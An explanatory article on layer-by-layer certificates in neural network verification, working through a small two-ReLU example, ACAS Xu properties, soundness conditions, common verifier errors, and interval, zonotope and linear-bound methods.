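# Layer-by-layer certificates in neural network verification

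## What is a layer-by-layer certificate?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a neural network behaves as intended on every input in a given set. Many verifiers work through the network one layer at a time. For each layer, they derive a layer constraint, which is a condition that all values reachable at that layer must satisfy. They succeed if the constraint on the output implies the intended behaviour. A layer-by-layer certificate is a record of these constraints and the numbers someone else would need to check them.

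### Networks and the running example

A feedforward network takes a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or the brightness of pixels, and passes it through a sequence of layers. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, usually in two steps. It first computes weighted sums of the incoming numbers and adds constants; the result for each neuron is the neuron's pre-activation. It then applies a nonlinear function to each pre-activation separately. Much of the verification literature concentrates on the ReLU, the function max(0, z), which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, a layer computes

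a = ReLU(W·x + b),

where x is the incoming list, and training has fixed the weights W and the constants b. The last layer often omits the ReLU.

Without nonlinear functions, the whole network would be a single linear formula, and we could find its largest output over a box of inputs by setting each input to its upper or lower bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient. ReLUs make verification hard because each one is either active (it outputs its pre-activation) or inactive (it outputs zero). A network with n ReLUs therefore has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, each with a different linear formula.

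The running example is a network small enough to work out by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- a1 = ReLU(z1) and a2 = ReLU(z2)
- y = a1 + a2

For example, the input (0.5, −0.25) gives z1 = 0.25 and z2 = 0.75, so y = 1. With two ReLUs, finding the largest possible y means checking four cases.

| z1 | z2 | Formula for y | Upper limit in this case |
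|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2, reached when x1 = 1 |
| at least 0 | negative | x1 + x2 | below 2, because x1 < x2 ≤ 1 |
| negative | at least 0 | x1 − x2 | below 2, because x1 < −x2 ≤ 1 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum of y is therefore 2, which the network reaches at every input with x1 = 1. The claims y ≤ 3.5 and y ≤ 2.5 are both true. But y ≤ 2.5 is harder to verify, because the verifier can overestimate the maximum by at most 0.5, compared with 1.5 for y ≤ 3.5.

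### Properties

Each of these claims is a property, which says that every input in a given set produces an output that satisfies a given condition. In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) write a property as a precondition φ, the set of inputs, and a postcondition ψ, the set of acceptable outputs. The property holds if every output that the network f can produce from an input in φ lies in ψ, or f(φ) ⊆ ψ. In the running example, φ is the square of inputs and ψ is the set of numbers up to 2.5 (or 3.5).

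The standard engineering example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers at first stored the advice for each situation in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used a prototype of these networks as its case study. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five numbers: the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks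 runs.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for this system. Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and coming closer, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. The aircraft are then less than a second apart, and the property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. Property 2 covers a distant and much slower intruder, and requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory. It was false for 35 of the 36 networks they tested. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The mistake was in the idea of correct behaviour on which they had based the property.

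The other common example is image robustness. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, shows a photograph of a giant panda that an image classifier labels "goldfish" after a small, specially computed change to the pixels. A robustness property rules this out around one image. Its input set contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε. Its output condition is that the original class scores higher than every other class. With ten classes, this gives nine inequalities on the output, each of the same kind as y ≤ 2.5. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include benchmarks on small colour photographs of 3,072 input numbers each, where ε is 2 or 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255.

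Robustness is a local property, tied to one sample input, whereas the ten ACAS Xu properties are global. An engineer can describe "a fast aircraft dead ahead" directly in feet, radians and feet per second. Singh and colleagues note that global properties give the stronger guarantee but are hard to state for images, where a single pixel has no clear meaning. Nobody can define the set of all panda pictures by conditions on pixel values, so researchers use neighbourhoods of known pictures instead.

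### Why testing does not settle the matter

An engineer could run the small network on a million random inputs and find no output above 2. This would be good evidence that y ≤ 2.5, but not a proof, because the square contains infinitely many other points. ACAS Xu has the same gap on a larger scale. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour between the tested points.

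Attack algorithms search more effectively than random sampling, typically by following the slope of the network's output towards a violation. But as Roth points out, we learn little from a failed attack about how the network would fare against a stronger one. A successful attack is conclusive because it produces a counterexample, a single input that breaks the property, which anyone can confirm by running the network once.

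A proof that no counterexample exists has to cover the whole input set. The table of four cases does this for the running example. For one ACAS Xu network, the same method would have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). Many of these can never occur, but checking the cases one by one is still infeasible. A certificate made of layer constraints can avoid this enumeration.

### A certificate as a chain of constraints

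Here is a certificate for the running example, found by hand. It starts from the input set and moves through the network.

1. **Inputs.** x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1.
2. **Pre-activations.** |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. To check this, note that |z1| + |z2| always equals one of z1 + z2, z1 − z2, −z1 + z2 and −z1 − z2. These are 2·x1, 2·x2, −2·x2 and −2·x1, and none of them can exceed 2.
3. **After the ReLUs.** a1 + a2 ≤ 2, because ReLU(z) is never larger than |z|.
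4. **Output.** y ≤ 2, because y = a1 + a2. Both y ≤ 2.5 and y ≤ 3.5 follow.

Each step uses one layer's arithmetic and the constraint just before it. A reader can therefore check each step separately, without considering the whole network or knowing how the constraint on z1 and z2 was found.

The constraints allow some values that the network cannot produce. For example, a1 = 0, a2 = −5 satisfies a1 + a2 ≤ 2, although no ReLU outputs −5. These extra values do not invalidate the proof, because a condition that holds for the whole set also holds for the reachable values inside it. The proof would be invalid if the constraints excluded a reachable value, since that value might violate the property.

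The constraint |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2 came from inspecting a symmetrical two-neuron network. A verifier needs an automatic method that works for thousands or millions of neurons, and the methods that take little compute produce cruder constraints, such as separate limits for each neuron. If the constraints are too crude, a valid chain can end in y ≤ 4, which is true of the running example but implies neither of the two properties.

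### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier that can't prove a tighter bound than y ≤ 4 has to answer "unknown". Verifiers can also answer "proved", or "refuted" with a counterexample. For example, the input (1, 0) refutes the property y ≤ 1.5 because it gives y = 2.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it can decide every property in its class. Soundness is the indispensable one of the two: a sound verifier that often answers "unknown" is merely weak, whereas nobody can rely on "proved" from an unsound one. Giving up completeness is common and often sensible, because deciding these questions is expensive. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions on inputs and outputs, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Their proof turns a logic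 puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three statements to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when at least one of the three statements is true and 0 when none is. A network that adds up these expressions reaches the full count exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and so a verifier that could decide every property quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly. (A further ReLU construction deals with inputs that lie between 0 and 1.)

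An incomplete verifier can leave many properties undecided. VNN-COMP 2026, the field's annual competition, included 186 ACAS Xu problems. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately plain baseline that runs an attack, then tries to prove the property by passing bounds through the layers, and returns "unknown" if neither works. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 54 of the properties and refuted 38, leaving about half undecided. Three tools with more elaborate methods settled all 186, proving 139 and refuting 47. Complete methods can also end without an answer when time runs out. In 2017 Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, timed out on four of the 45 networks for property 1, which limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow.

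Many verifiers take as input a description of a violation, for example "x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and y > 2.5", and search for values that satisfy it. They report "unsat" (unsatisfiable) when they have proved that no such values exist, which means the property holds, and "sat" when they have found a counterexample.

An "unsat" answer is not always backed by a proof. SobolBox, another entrant in 2026, samples the network at many points, improves the most extreme ones by optimisation, and reports "unsat" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. That range can be too narrow because the search may miss the real extreme. SobolBox's developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, so they are closer to test results than to proofs.

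A "sat" answer is also easier for an outsider to confirm than an "unsat" answer. When tools disagreed in the competition, the organisers required the tool that reported a violation to produce an input, and they ran the network on it. They had no comparable check for "unsat". Ladner and colleagues name requiring proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal, and a certificate is such a proof.

### Origins

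The idea of propagating constraints through a computation step by step is much older than its use on neural networks. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a way to analyse ordinary programs. The analysis runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. For example, given only that a variable lies between 0 and 10, it computes a range that includes every value the next instruction could produce. Neural networks are convenient to analyse this way because they typically have no loops, but their many nonlinear steps led researchers to design new kinds of description.

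The practice of attaching a proof for someone else to check comes from a separate source, George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997). The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys a safety policy, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient has to trust the checker but not the supplier.

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small neural networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex could handle an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, by letting a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent temporarily and then repairing the mismatch. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when repeated repairs fail. Reluplex treats the network as a whole and is complete, but its 41 successful proofs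 of property 1 took more than four and a half days of computing in total. In 2026 the competition allowed 116 seconds per problem, and the three best tools, running on newer hardware, solved all 186 problems within that limit.

Much of the speed comes from a line of verifiers that began to appear in 2018, including Fast-Lin, DeepZ and CROWN. They gave up completeness and computed sound bounds layer by layer, which let them handle far larger networks. Singh and colleagues cite applications of these methods to networks with up to a million neurons. Later work added case-splitting to the fast bounds. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, descends directly from CROWN and combines the two.

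## What conditions make a chain of layer constraints a proof?

A chain of layer constraints proves a property if every input in the input set satisfies the first constraint, each layer maps all points satisfying one constraint to points satisfying the next, and the last constraint implies the output condition. A verifier can violate these requirements and still produce answers that look right.

### The chain theorem

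Write the network as a sequence of K steps, so that f(x) = gK(…g2(g1(x))…). In the running example K is 3: g1 computes z1 and z2, g2 applies the ReLUs, and g3 adds a1 and a2. Let Ck be the set of values that the certificate allows after step k, and let C0 be the set it allows at the input. The property with input set φ and acceptable outputs ψ holds if:

1. every input in φ lies in C0;
2. for each k from 1 to K, gk sends every point of C(k−1) to a point of Ck;
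3. every point of CK lies in ψ.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Take any input x in φ, and let v0 = x and vk = gk(v(k−1)) for each layer k from 1 to K. By condition 1, v0 lies in C0. If v(k−1) lies in C(k−1), then vk lies in Ck by condition 2. By induction, vK = f(x) lies in CK, so it lies in ψ by condition 3. Since x was arbitrary, the property holds for every input in φ.

In the hand-made certificate for the running example, C0 is the square of inputs, C1 is |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, C2 is a1 + a2 ≤ 2 and C3 is y ≤ 2.

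Condition 2 must hold at every point of C(k−1), including points that the network never produces, so it can fail even when the property is true. A failure shows only that these particular constraints don't prove the property. In the running example, y ≥ 0 is true but doesn't follow from a1 + a2 ≤ 2, which allows a1 = 0 and a2 = −5. Adding a1 ≥ 0 and a2 ≥ 0 to C2 repairs the chain.

Because condition 2 covers whole sets, the last part of a chain is also a proof by itself that any point in C2 leads to an acceptable output, whatever input it came from. Cheng and Yan (2020) used this in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* to avoid repeating a full verification after engineers enlarge the input set. In one of their examples, two inputs that ranged from −1 to 1 now range from −1 to 1.1. The old proof required a neuron two layers in to stay between 0 and 12. Recomputed interval bounds,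 which limit each neuron separately, reach 12.4, above the old limit. But an exact calculation over just those two layers gives a maximum of 6.2, so the enlarged set still satisfies the old constraint and the rest of the old chain applies unchanged.

### Local soundness

A verifier needs a general rule that computes Ck from C(k−1) and satisfies condition 2 every time. Abstract interpretation has a standard notation for this requirement, which Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) use in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*. Let f be one operation, such as a ReLU. Let a be a recorded constraint on its input, and γ(a) the set of actual values that satisfy a. Let f♯ be the rule that turns a into a constraint on the output. The rule is sound if, for every constraint a and every set of values c,

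c ⊆ γ(a) implies f(c) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

With interval bounds, a is a pair (l, u), and γ(a) is the set of numbers from l to u. A rule for the ReLU can return (max(0, l), max(0, u)). This rule is sound because the ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so an input between l and u gives an output between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

A programmer might instead write a rule that returns (0, u), because a ReLU never outputs a negative number and never increases a positive one. This is sound as long as u is at least 0. But given the bounds (−3, −1), the rule returns (0, −1), which is an empty interval, although the ReLU outputs 0. Any condition holds for all members of an empty set, so a verifier with this rule could "prove" anything about the output.

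Local soundness is enough to prove soundness for a whole network, even one whose layers branch and rejoin. A computation graph has a node for each operation and an edge for each value that passes between operations. If the graph has no loops, we can list its nodes so that each one comes after all the nodes that feed it. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) derives soundness for the whole graph by induction along this list. If every value computed so far in a run satisfies its constraint, then so do the next node's inputs, and local soundness guarantees that the node's output satisfies its constraint too.

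The argument does not depend on the network's depth or shape, so a developer can prove one theorem for each kind of operation instead of one for each network. Researchers usually write these proofs by hand, though software can now generate some of them.

### Bounds inside a relaxation

Some rules need more than the constraint on the previous layer. They also use numerical bounds on a neuron, and they are sound only if those bounds are correct. The most important example is the relaxation of an unstable ReLU, whose pre-activation z has a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. DeepPoly, a widely used verification method, replaces a = ReLU(z) with a region that contains it. Its upper edge is a straight line:

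a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The line passes through the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU lies on or below it when z is between l and u, but above it otherwise, which makes the inequality false. The rule is therefore sound only if l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the set.

In the running example, z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2. With these bounds, the upper lines are a1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 and a2 ≤ (z2 + 2)/2. Adding them and using z1 + z2 = 2·x1 gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, which proves y ≤ 3.5 but not y ≤ 2.5.

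Suppose someone instead runs the network on a sample of inputs near the centre of the square, sees z1 and z2 stay between −0.8 and 0.8, and uses those numbers as bounds. The same calculation gives y ≤ x1 + 0.8 ≤ 1.8. A wider sample might suggest −1.5 and 1.5, which would give y ≤ x1 + 1.5 ≤ 2.5.

| Bounds used for z1 and z2 | Conclusion | Is the conclusion true? | Is the proof valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
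| −2 to 2 | y ≤ 3 | yes | yes |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | y ≤ 2.5 | yes | no |
| −0.8 to 0.8 | y ≤ 1.8 | no | no |

The input (1, 0) gives y = 2, so a single run of the network exposes the error with 0.8. Testing the output can't expose the error with 1.5, because the true maximum is 2 and every output satisfies y ≤ 2.5. Even the intermediate formula y ≤ x1 + 1.5 is true for every input in the square.

The false statements are about the hidden neurons. At the input (1, 1), z1 = 2 and a1 = 2, but the line computed from 1.5 allows a1 to be at most 1.75. About one random input in eight takes z1 or z2 outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, so comparing hidden values with the recorded bounds would soon reveal the mistake. (Passing such a comparison would still not prove that the bounds are right.)

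An invalid step that happens to give a true conclusion is dangerous because the verifier will use it again. If the network's output were a1 alone, the same line would give a1 ≤ 1.75, which is false at (1, 1).

In this network, any symmetrical bound from 1 up to 2 is wrong for z1 and z2 but still leads to a true conclusion about y. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) found a similar margin in real verifiers. They trained networks with known counterexamples that attacks fail to find, then damaged two verifiers by shrinking the bounds on the inputs and hidden layers. Across four small image networks, they had to shrink the bounds by 26% to 50% before a damaged verifier declared even one of the false properties proved, so the test would have missed a smaller error.

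*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out another reason that correct answers are weak evidence of valid reasoning. On a benchmark with equal numbers of true and false properties, a program that answers at random is right half the time.

Sampling can still help choose which bounds to prove. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes a tool called CoVeNN, which uses samples to propose tight bounds and then tries to prove them with a sound verifier. If the verifier can't prove a bound, CoVeNN loosens it to what the verifier did prove. In the running example, CoVeNN might propose z1 ≤ 1.5. If the verifier can prove only that z1 − 1.5 ≤ 0.5, the usable bound is z1 ≤ 2.

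Another option is to state the sampled bounds as an assumption. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* for an Audi network that takes camera images and suggests where a car should drive next. When they allowed all possible pixel values, they always found counterexamples, but these were images unlike anything a camera would record. They therefore recorded the range of values that neurons near the end of the network took on the training data, and checked the remaining layers for every value in that range. A new image may produce values outside the range, so they propose a monitor that warns when this happens. The proof is conditional and does not cover images that trigger the warning.

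Each bound must also hold everywhere the verifier uses it. For example, z1 ≤ 1 holds when x1 ≤ 0, because x2 is at most 1, but it fails in the other half of the square, where z1 reaches 2. This matters for verifiers that split a problem into many cases, because the tighter bounds from one case may not hold in the others.

### Splitting into cases

A case split is valid if every input in φ belongs to at least one case and the verifier proves the property in every case. Cases may overlap, which wastes time but doesn't invalidate the proof. Splitting a ReLU into z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 is therefore fine, but splitting it into z > 0 and z < 0 leaves out any input where z = 0.

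The running example had four cases, one for each combination of signs of z1 and z2. If a program omits the case in which both are at least 0, the other three seem to prove y < 2, which is false at (1, 0). If it omits the case in which both are negative, the remaining cases still give the true bound y ≤ 2, but the argument doesn't cover inputs such as (−0.5, 0).

This failure can be hard to notice because of how verifiers organise their work. VERAPAK, for example, keeps a queue of undecided boxes of inputs. It takes a box from the queue, tries to verify it, and cuts it into smaller boxes if the attempt fails. It finishes when the queue is empty. If a programming error drops one of the smaller boxes, the queue still empties, and VERAPAK has no record that anything is missing. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, therefore proved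 that the cutting procedure loses nothing by showing that the smaller boxes lie inside the original, do not overlap in volume, and have volumes that add up to that of the original.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how easy it is to detect dropped cases. They made the same two verifiers discard a random share of the new cases in each round of splitting. Neither damaged verifier accepted any of the false properties until that share reached 38% to 45%.

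### Values that bypass a layer

The chain theorem treats the network as a single sequence in which each step uses only the values from the previous step. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a value past one or more layers and add it back later. The theorem still applies if Ck constrains every value that the rest of the network needs, including those that bypass layer k.

Suppose we add a skip connection to the running example, so that y = a1 + a2 + x1. The computation after the ReLUs now depends on x1 as well as a1 and a2. The old constraint a1 + a2 ≤ 2 doesn't limit x1, so it gives no upper limit on y. A verifier that overlooked the connection would report y ≤ 2, although the input (1, 0) now gives y = 3. Adding −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 to the constraint gives the correct limit, y ≤ 3.

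CoVeNN, which divides large networks into blocks, similarly requires the inputs to each block to form a cut of the computation graph, so that every value crossing the cut is constrained.

Separate limits on the values that cross a cut are enough for soundness, but the bound they give can be loose. If the skip connection subtracted x1 instead, the limits a1 + a2 ≤ 2 and x1 ≥ −1 would again give y ≤ 3. The joint constraint a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1, which also holds throughout the square, gives y ≤ 1.

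### Negating the output condition

A verifier that searches for violations needs the negation of the output condition. If that negation is wrong, even a correct search looks for the wrong violations.

A common source of error is that negation turns "and" into "or". The claim −1 ≤ y ≤ 1.5 is false for the running example, and its violation is "y < −1 or y > 1.5". If someone writes "and" instead, the verifier correctly reports that no number satisfies both inequalities, and the user concludes that the false property holds. A robustness property with ten classes has the same form, since it is violated if at least one of the nine other classes scores at least as high as the original class. With "and" in place of "or", the verifier would only have to prove that the nine never all do so at once, which is a much easier and much weaker claim.

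For some properties, the correct condition for a violation uses "and". For example, an input violates property 3 of ACAS Xu if the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores, which is four inequalities joined by "and".

The negated property must also include the correct boundary values. To prove y < 2, a verifier must show that y ≥ 2 has no solution. If it is given y > 2 instead, it will find no solution, but this proves only y ≤ 2, and y < 2 is false at (1, 0), where y = 2. For a classifier, the same choice determines whether a tie between two classes counts as a violation.

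Cheng and Yan define a set of safe outputs and require the network's outputs to stay inside it, while Cheng and colleagues use ψ for a "risk condition", which describes the outputs that must never occur. Someone who copies a formula from one convention into a tool that expects the other will verify the opposite of what they intended.

### The rule, the program and the model

A verifier can give a false answer even if every rule it uses is mathematically sound. The program that applies the rules may contain an error, or the description of the network it receives may be wrong.

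Zhou and colleagues found a programming error in how auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds for several verifiers, handled average pooling. This operation slides a window over an image and replaces the numbers inside it with their average. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so that successive positions never overlapped. When a network used a different step size, the bounds were incorrect, and auto_LiRPA gave no warning. Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, relied on the library, and both reported false properties as proved. Because they shared the faulty code, their agreement was not independent confirmation of the results. The developers have since fixed the error.

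VERAPAK's cutting procedure also shows why a proof about a method does not automatically cover the program that implements it. Davis and colleagues proved their result for a model that uses exact real numbers, written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. VERAPAK itself runs in Python with rounded arithmetic. Davis and colleagues tested the Python code on 100,000 generated boxes and found no violations, allowing for small rounding differences. These tests are good evidence that the program follows the model, but they do not prove it.

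The description of the network can be wrong even if the verifier is flawless. Engineers usually train a network in one software system and export it to another format for verification. George and colleagues list details that can change during export, such as how image borders are handled, how numbers are ordered in an array, or how input data is prepared. The certificate then applies to a different network from the one deployed. In the running example, suppose the verifier assumes that software scales each sensor reading to between −1 and 1, but the deployed system skips this step and passes on readings between −2 and 2. The proof of y ≤ 2 is still valid for the stated inputs, but the deployed network can output 4.

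TorchLean reduces this risk by using one graph as the reference for both running and verifying a network. Some gaps remain, because fast GPU code runs outside the proof system, and hardware rounds results while most proofs assume exact arithmetic.

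## How do verifiers compute the constraints for each layer?

Verifiers apply a fixed rule to each kind of operation in the network. Weighted sums are easy to handle exactly, but the rule for an unstable ReLU usually has to include some values the network can't produce. Most verifiers use interval bounds, zonotopes, linear bounds or a combination of them. These methods differ in how much they record about the relationships between neurons, and therefore in how much time and memory they need. In the running example, the actual range of y is 0 to 2. Interval bounds give 0 to 4, zonotopes give −1 to 3, and linear bounds give 0 to 3 with well-chosen lines.

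### Interval bounds

For a linear layer, it's convenient to rewrite each neuron's lower limit l and upper limit u as a centre μ = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. The layer's weights W and constants b then give

- new centre = W·μ + b
- new radius = |W|·r

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The centre goes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius needs absolute values because, in the worst case, each incoming value moves in whichever direction increases the sum, and a negative weight only reverses that direction. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use this form because it takes two matrix multiplications, while working with l and u directly takes four.

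For a ReLU, the verifier switches back to the bounds l and u and applies the ReLU to each. The same method works for any function that never decreases.

In the running example:

1. **Inputs.** x1 and x2 have centre 0 and radius 1.
2. **Pre-activations.** z1 and z2 have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so each lies between −2 and 2.
3. **After the ReLUs.** a1 and a2 lie between 0 and 2, which is centre 1 and radius 1.
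4. **Output.** y has centre 2 and radius 2, so it lies between 0 and 4.

The result y ≤ 4 is too loose to prove y ≤ 3.5 or y ≤ 2.5. Yet the limits on every hidden neuron are exact, since each neuron reaches both ends of its range. The error comes from the final addition, which combines the maximum values of a1 and a2 even though a1 equals 2 only at the input (1, 1) and a2 equals 2 only at (1, −1).

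Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this error by combining the last layer with the output condition before computing any limits. Suppose the network had outputs s1 = a1 + a2 and s2 = a1, and we wanted to prove s1 ≥ s2. Separate intervals give s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≤ 2, so we can only prove s1 − s2 ≥ −2. Subtracting the formulas first gives s1 − s2 = a2, which is at least 0.

Interval bounds are often too loose for networks trained in the usual way, but developers can train a network to have tight ones. Gowal and colleagues did this for handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of test images that were misclassified or not proved robust fell to 8.05%, from 19.32% for the best earlier method. (They used a slower exact solver for the final check.)

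### Why interval bounds get worse with depth

Consider a layer that rotates the plane by 45 degrees:

(x1, x2) → ((x1 − x2)/√2, (x1 + x2)/√2)

If the inputs fill the square from −1 to 1, the outputs of the first rotation layer fill a diamond whose corners lie √2 from the centre. Interval bounds can describe only upright boxes, so the verifier encloses the diamond in a box of radius √2. No input produces the corners of this box. A second rotation layer rotates the whole box, including these corners, and the verifier has to enclose the result in a box of radius 2.

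| Rotation layers | True range of the first coordinate | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −1.41 to 1.41 | −1.41 to 1.41 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| 4 | −1 to 1 | −4 to 4 |
| 10 | −1 to 1 | −32 to 32 |

Ten rotations add up to 450 degrees, or one and a quarter turns, so the true set is the original square again, but the box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide. Adding ReLUs doesn't prevent this growth. If each layer adds 100 to its values before the ReLU and the next layer subtracts it, every ReLU is active and the intervals grow exactly as before.

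Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), the width grows roughly as ρᵏ over k layers with weights W, where ρ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of |W|. For the rotation, ρ = √2.

They also measured the effect in practice when they divided the verifier CROWN between two graphics processors (GPUs). To limit communication between the GPUs, they used interval bounds for some hidden neurons. They tested three digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. With two layers, the output bounds matched those from a single GPU almost perfectly. With four layers, they were off by up to 5.6, and with six, by up to 792. All the bounds were still sound.

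### Zonotopes

A verifier can avoid the wrapping effect by recording which neurons depend on the same inputs. A zonotope does this by writing every value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1:

v = c + g1·e1 + g2·e2 + …

The lowest possible value of v is c − (|g1| + |g2| + …), and the highest is c + (|g1| + |g2| + …). If the same symbol appears in two neurons, it must take the same value in both.

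This method handles linear layers exactly, because a weighted sum of such formulas is another formula of the same kind. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the new coefficient matrix as W times the old one, and the new centres as W times the old centres plus b.

In the running example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. The possible pairs (z1, z2) form exactly the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. The zonotope method therefore automatically finds the constraint used in the hand-made certificate. It also handles the ten rotations exactly. The first coordinate ends up as −e2, which lies between −1 and 1.

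ReLUs are harder. If a neuron is always active, its output formula is a copy of its input formula, and if it is always inactive, the output is 0. For an unstable neuron, the ReLU's graph bends at zero, and no formula in the existing symbols can follow the bend. DeepZ, the best-known zonotope verifier, encloses the graph in a parallelogram by adding a new noise symbol:

a = λ·z + μ + μ·e_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λ·l/2.

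This contains the ReLU because the difference ReLU(z) − λ·z always lies between 0 and 2μ, which is exactly the range of μ + μ·e_new. The difference is 0 at z = 0, 2μ at both ends of z's range, and linear between these points.

With l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and μ are ½:

- a1 = ½ + ½·e1 + ½·e2 + ½·e3
- a2 = ½ + ½·e1 − ½·e2 + ½·e4
- y = 1 + e1 + ½·e3 + ½·e4

The symbol e2 cancels in the sum, and y lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1 + 2 = 3. The upper bound proves y ≤ 3.5 but not y ≤ 2.5.

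The lower limit is worse than the 0 from interval bounds because the parallelogram contains negative values, which a ReLU never outputs. At z = −2, for example, it includes every a between −1 and 0. The parallelogram has a smaller area than the box (4 compared with 8), but neither region contains the other, so the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls them incomparable. Both sets of limits are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the better limit at each end, which gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 3.

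*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses bounds from another method on the input to each ReLU. If these bounds narrow the range of at least one neuron, the resulting zonotope is strictly smaller than DeepZ's.

The noise term can be wider than necessary but never narrower. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) works through a network with the same weights as the running example, but with inputs between 0 and 1. On these inputs, z1 is never negative, so its ReLU needs no new symbol. z2 ranges from −1 to 1, and the paper gives its new symbol a coefficient of 0.5, which leads to 0 ≤ y ≤ 3. The formula above gives a coefficient of 0.25 and the tighter result 0 ≤ y ≤ 2.5. Both results are sound because they contain the true range, 0 to 2.

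### Linear bounds and backward substitution

CROWN and DeepPoly place each ReLU between two straight lines, then combine the lines into a formula in terms of the network's inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN. DeepPoly comes from abstract interpretation but computes the same kind of bounds.

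The smallest convex region that contains an unstable ReLU is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its edges are a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the upper line introduced earlier. CROWN keeps the upper line and replaces the two lower edges with a single line through the origin:

α·z ≤ a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), where α is any number from 0 to 1.

With one lower line and one upper line, every substitution produces a single linear formula. In the running example, the bounds are α·z ≤ a ≤ z/2 + 1.

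The verifier then works backwards from the quantity it wants to bound. For an upper limit, the steps are:

1. Write the quantity as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive, or with its lower line if its weight is negative. Replace an always-active ReLU with its pre-activation, and an always-inactive one with 0.
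3. Replace each pre-activation with its formula in terms of the layer before, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only inputs remain.
5. Set each input to whichever end of its range makes the formula largest.

For a lower limit, the verifier swaps the two lines in step 2 and makes the formula as small as possible in step 5.

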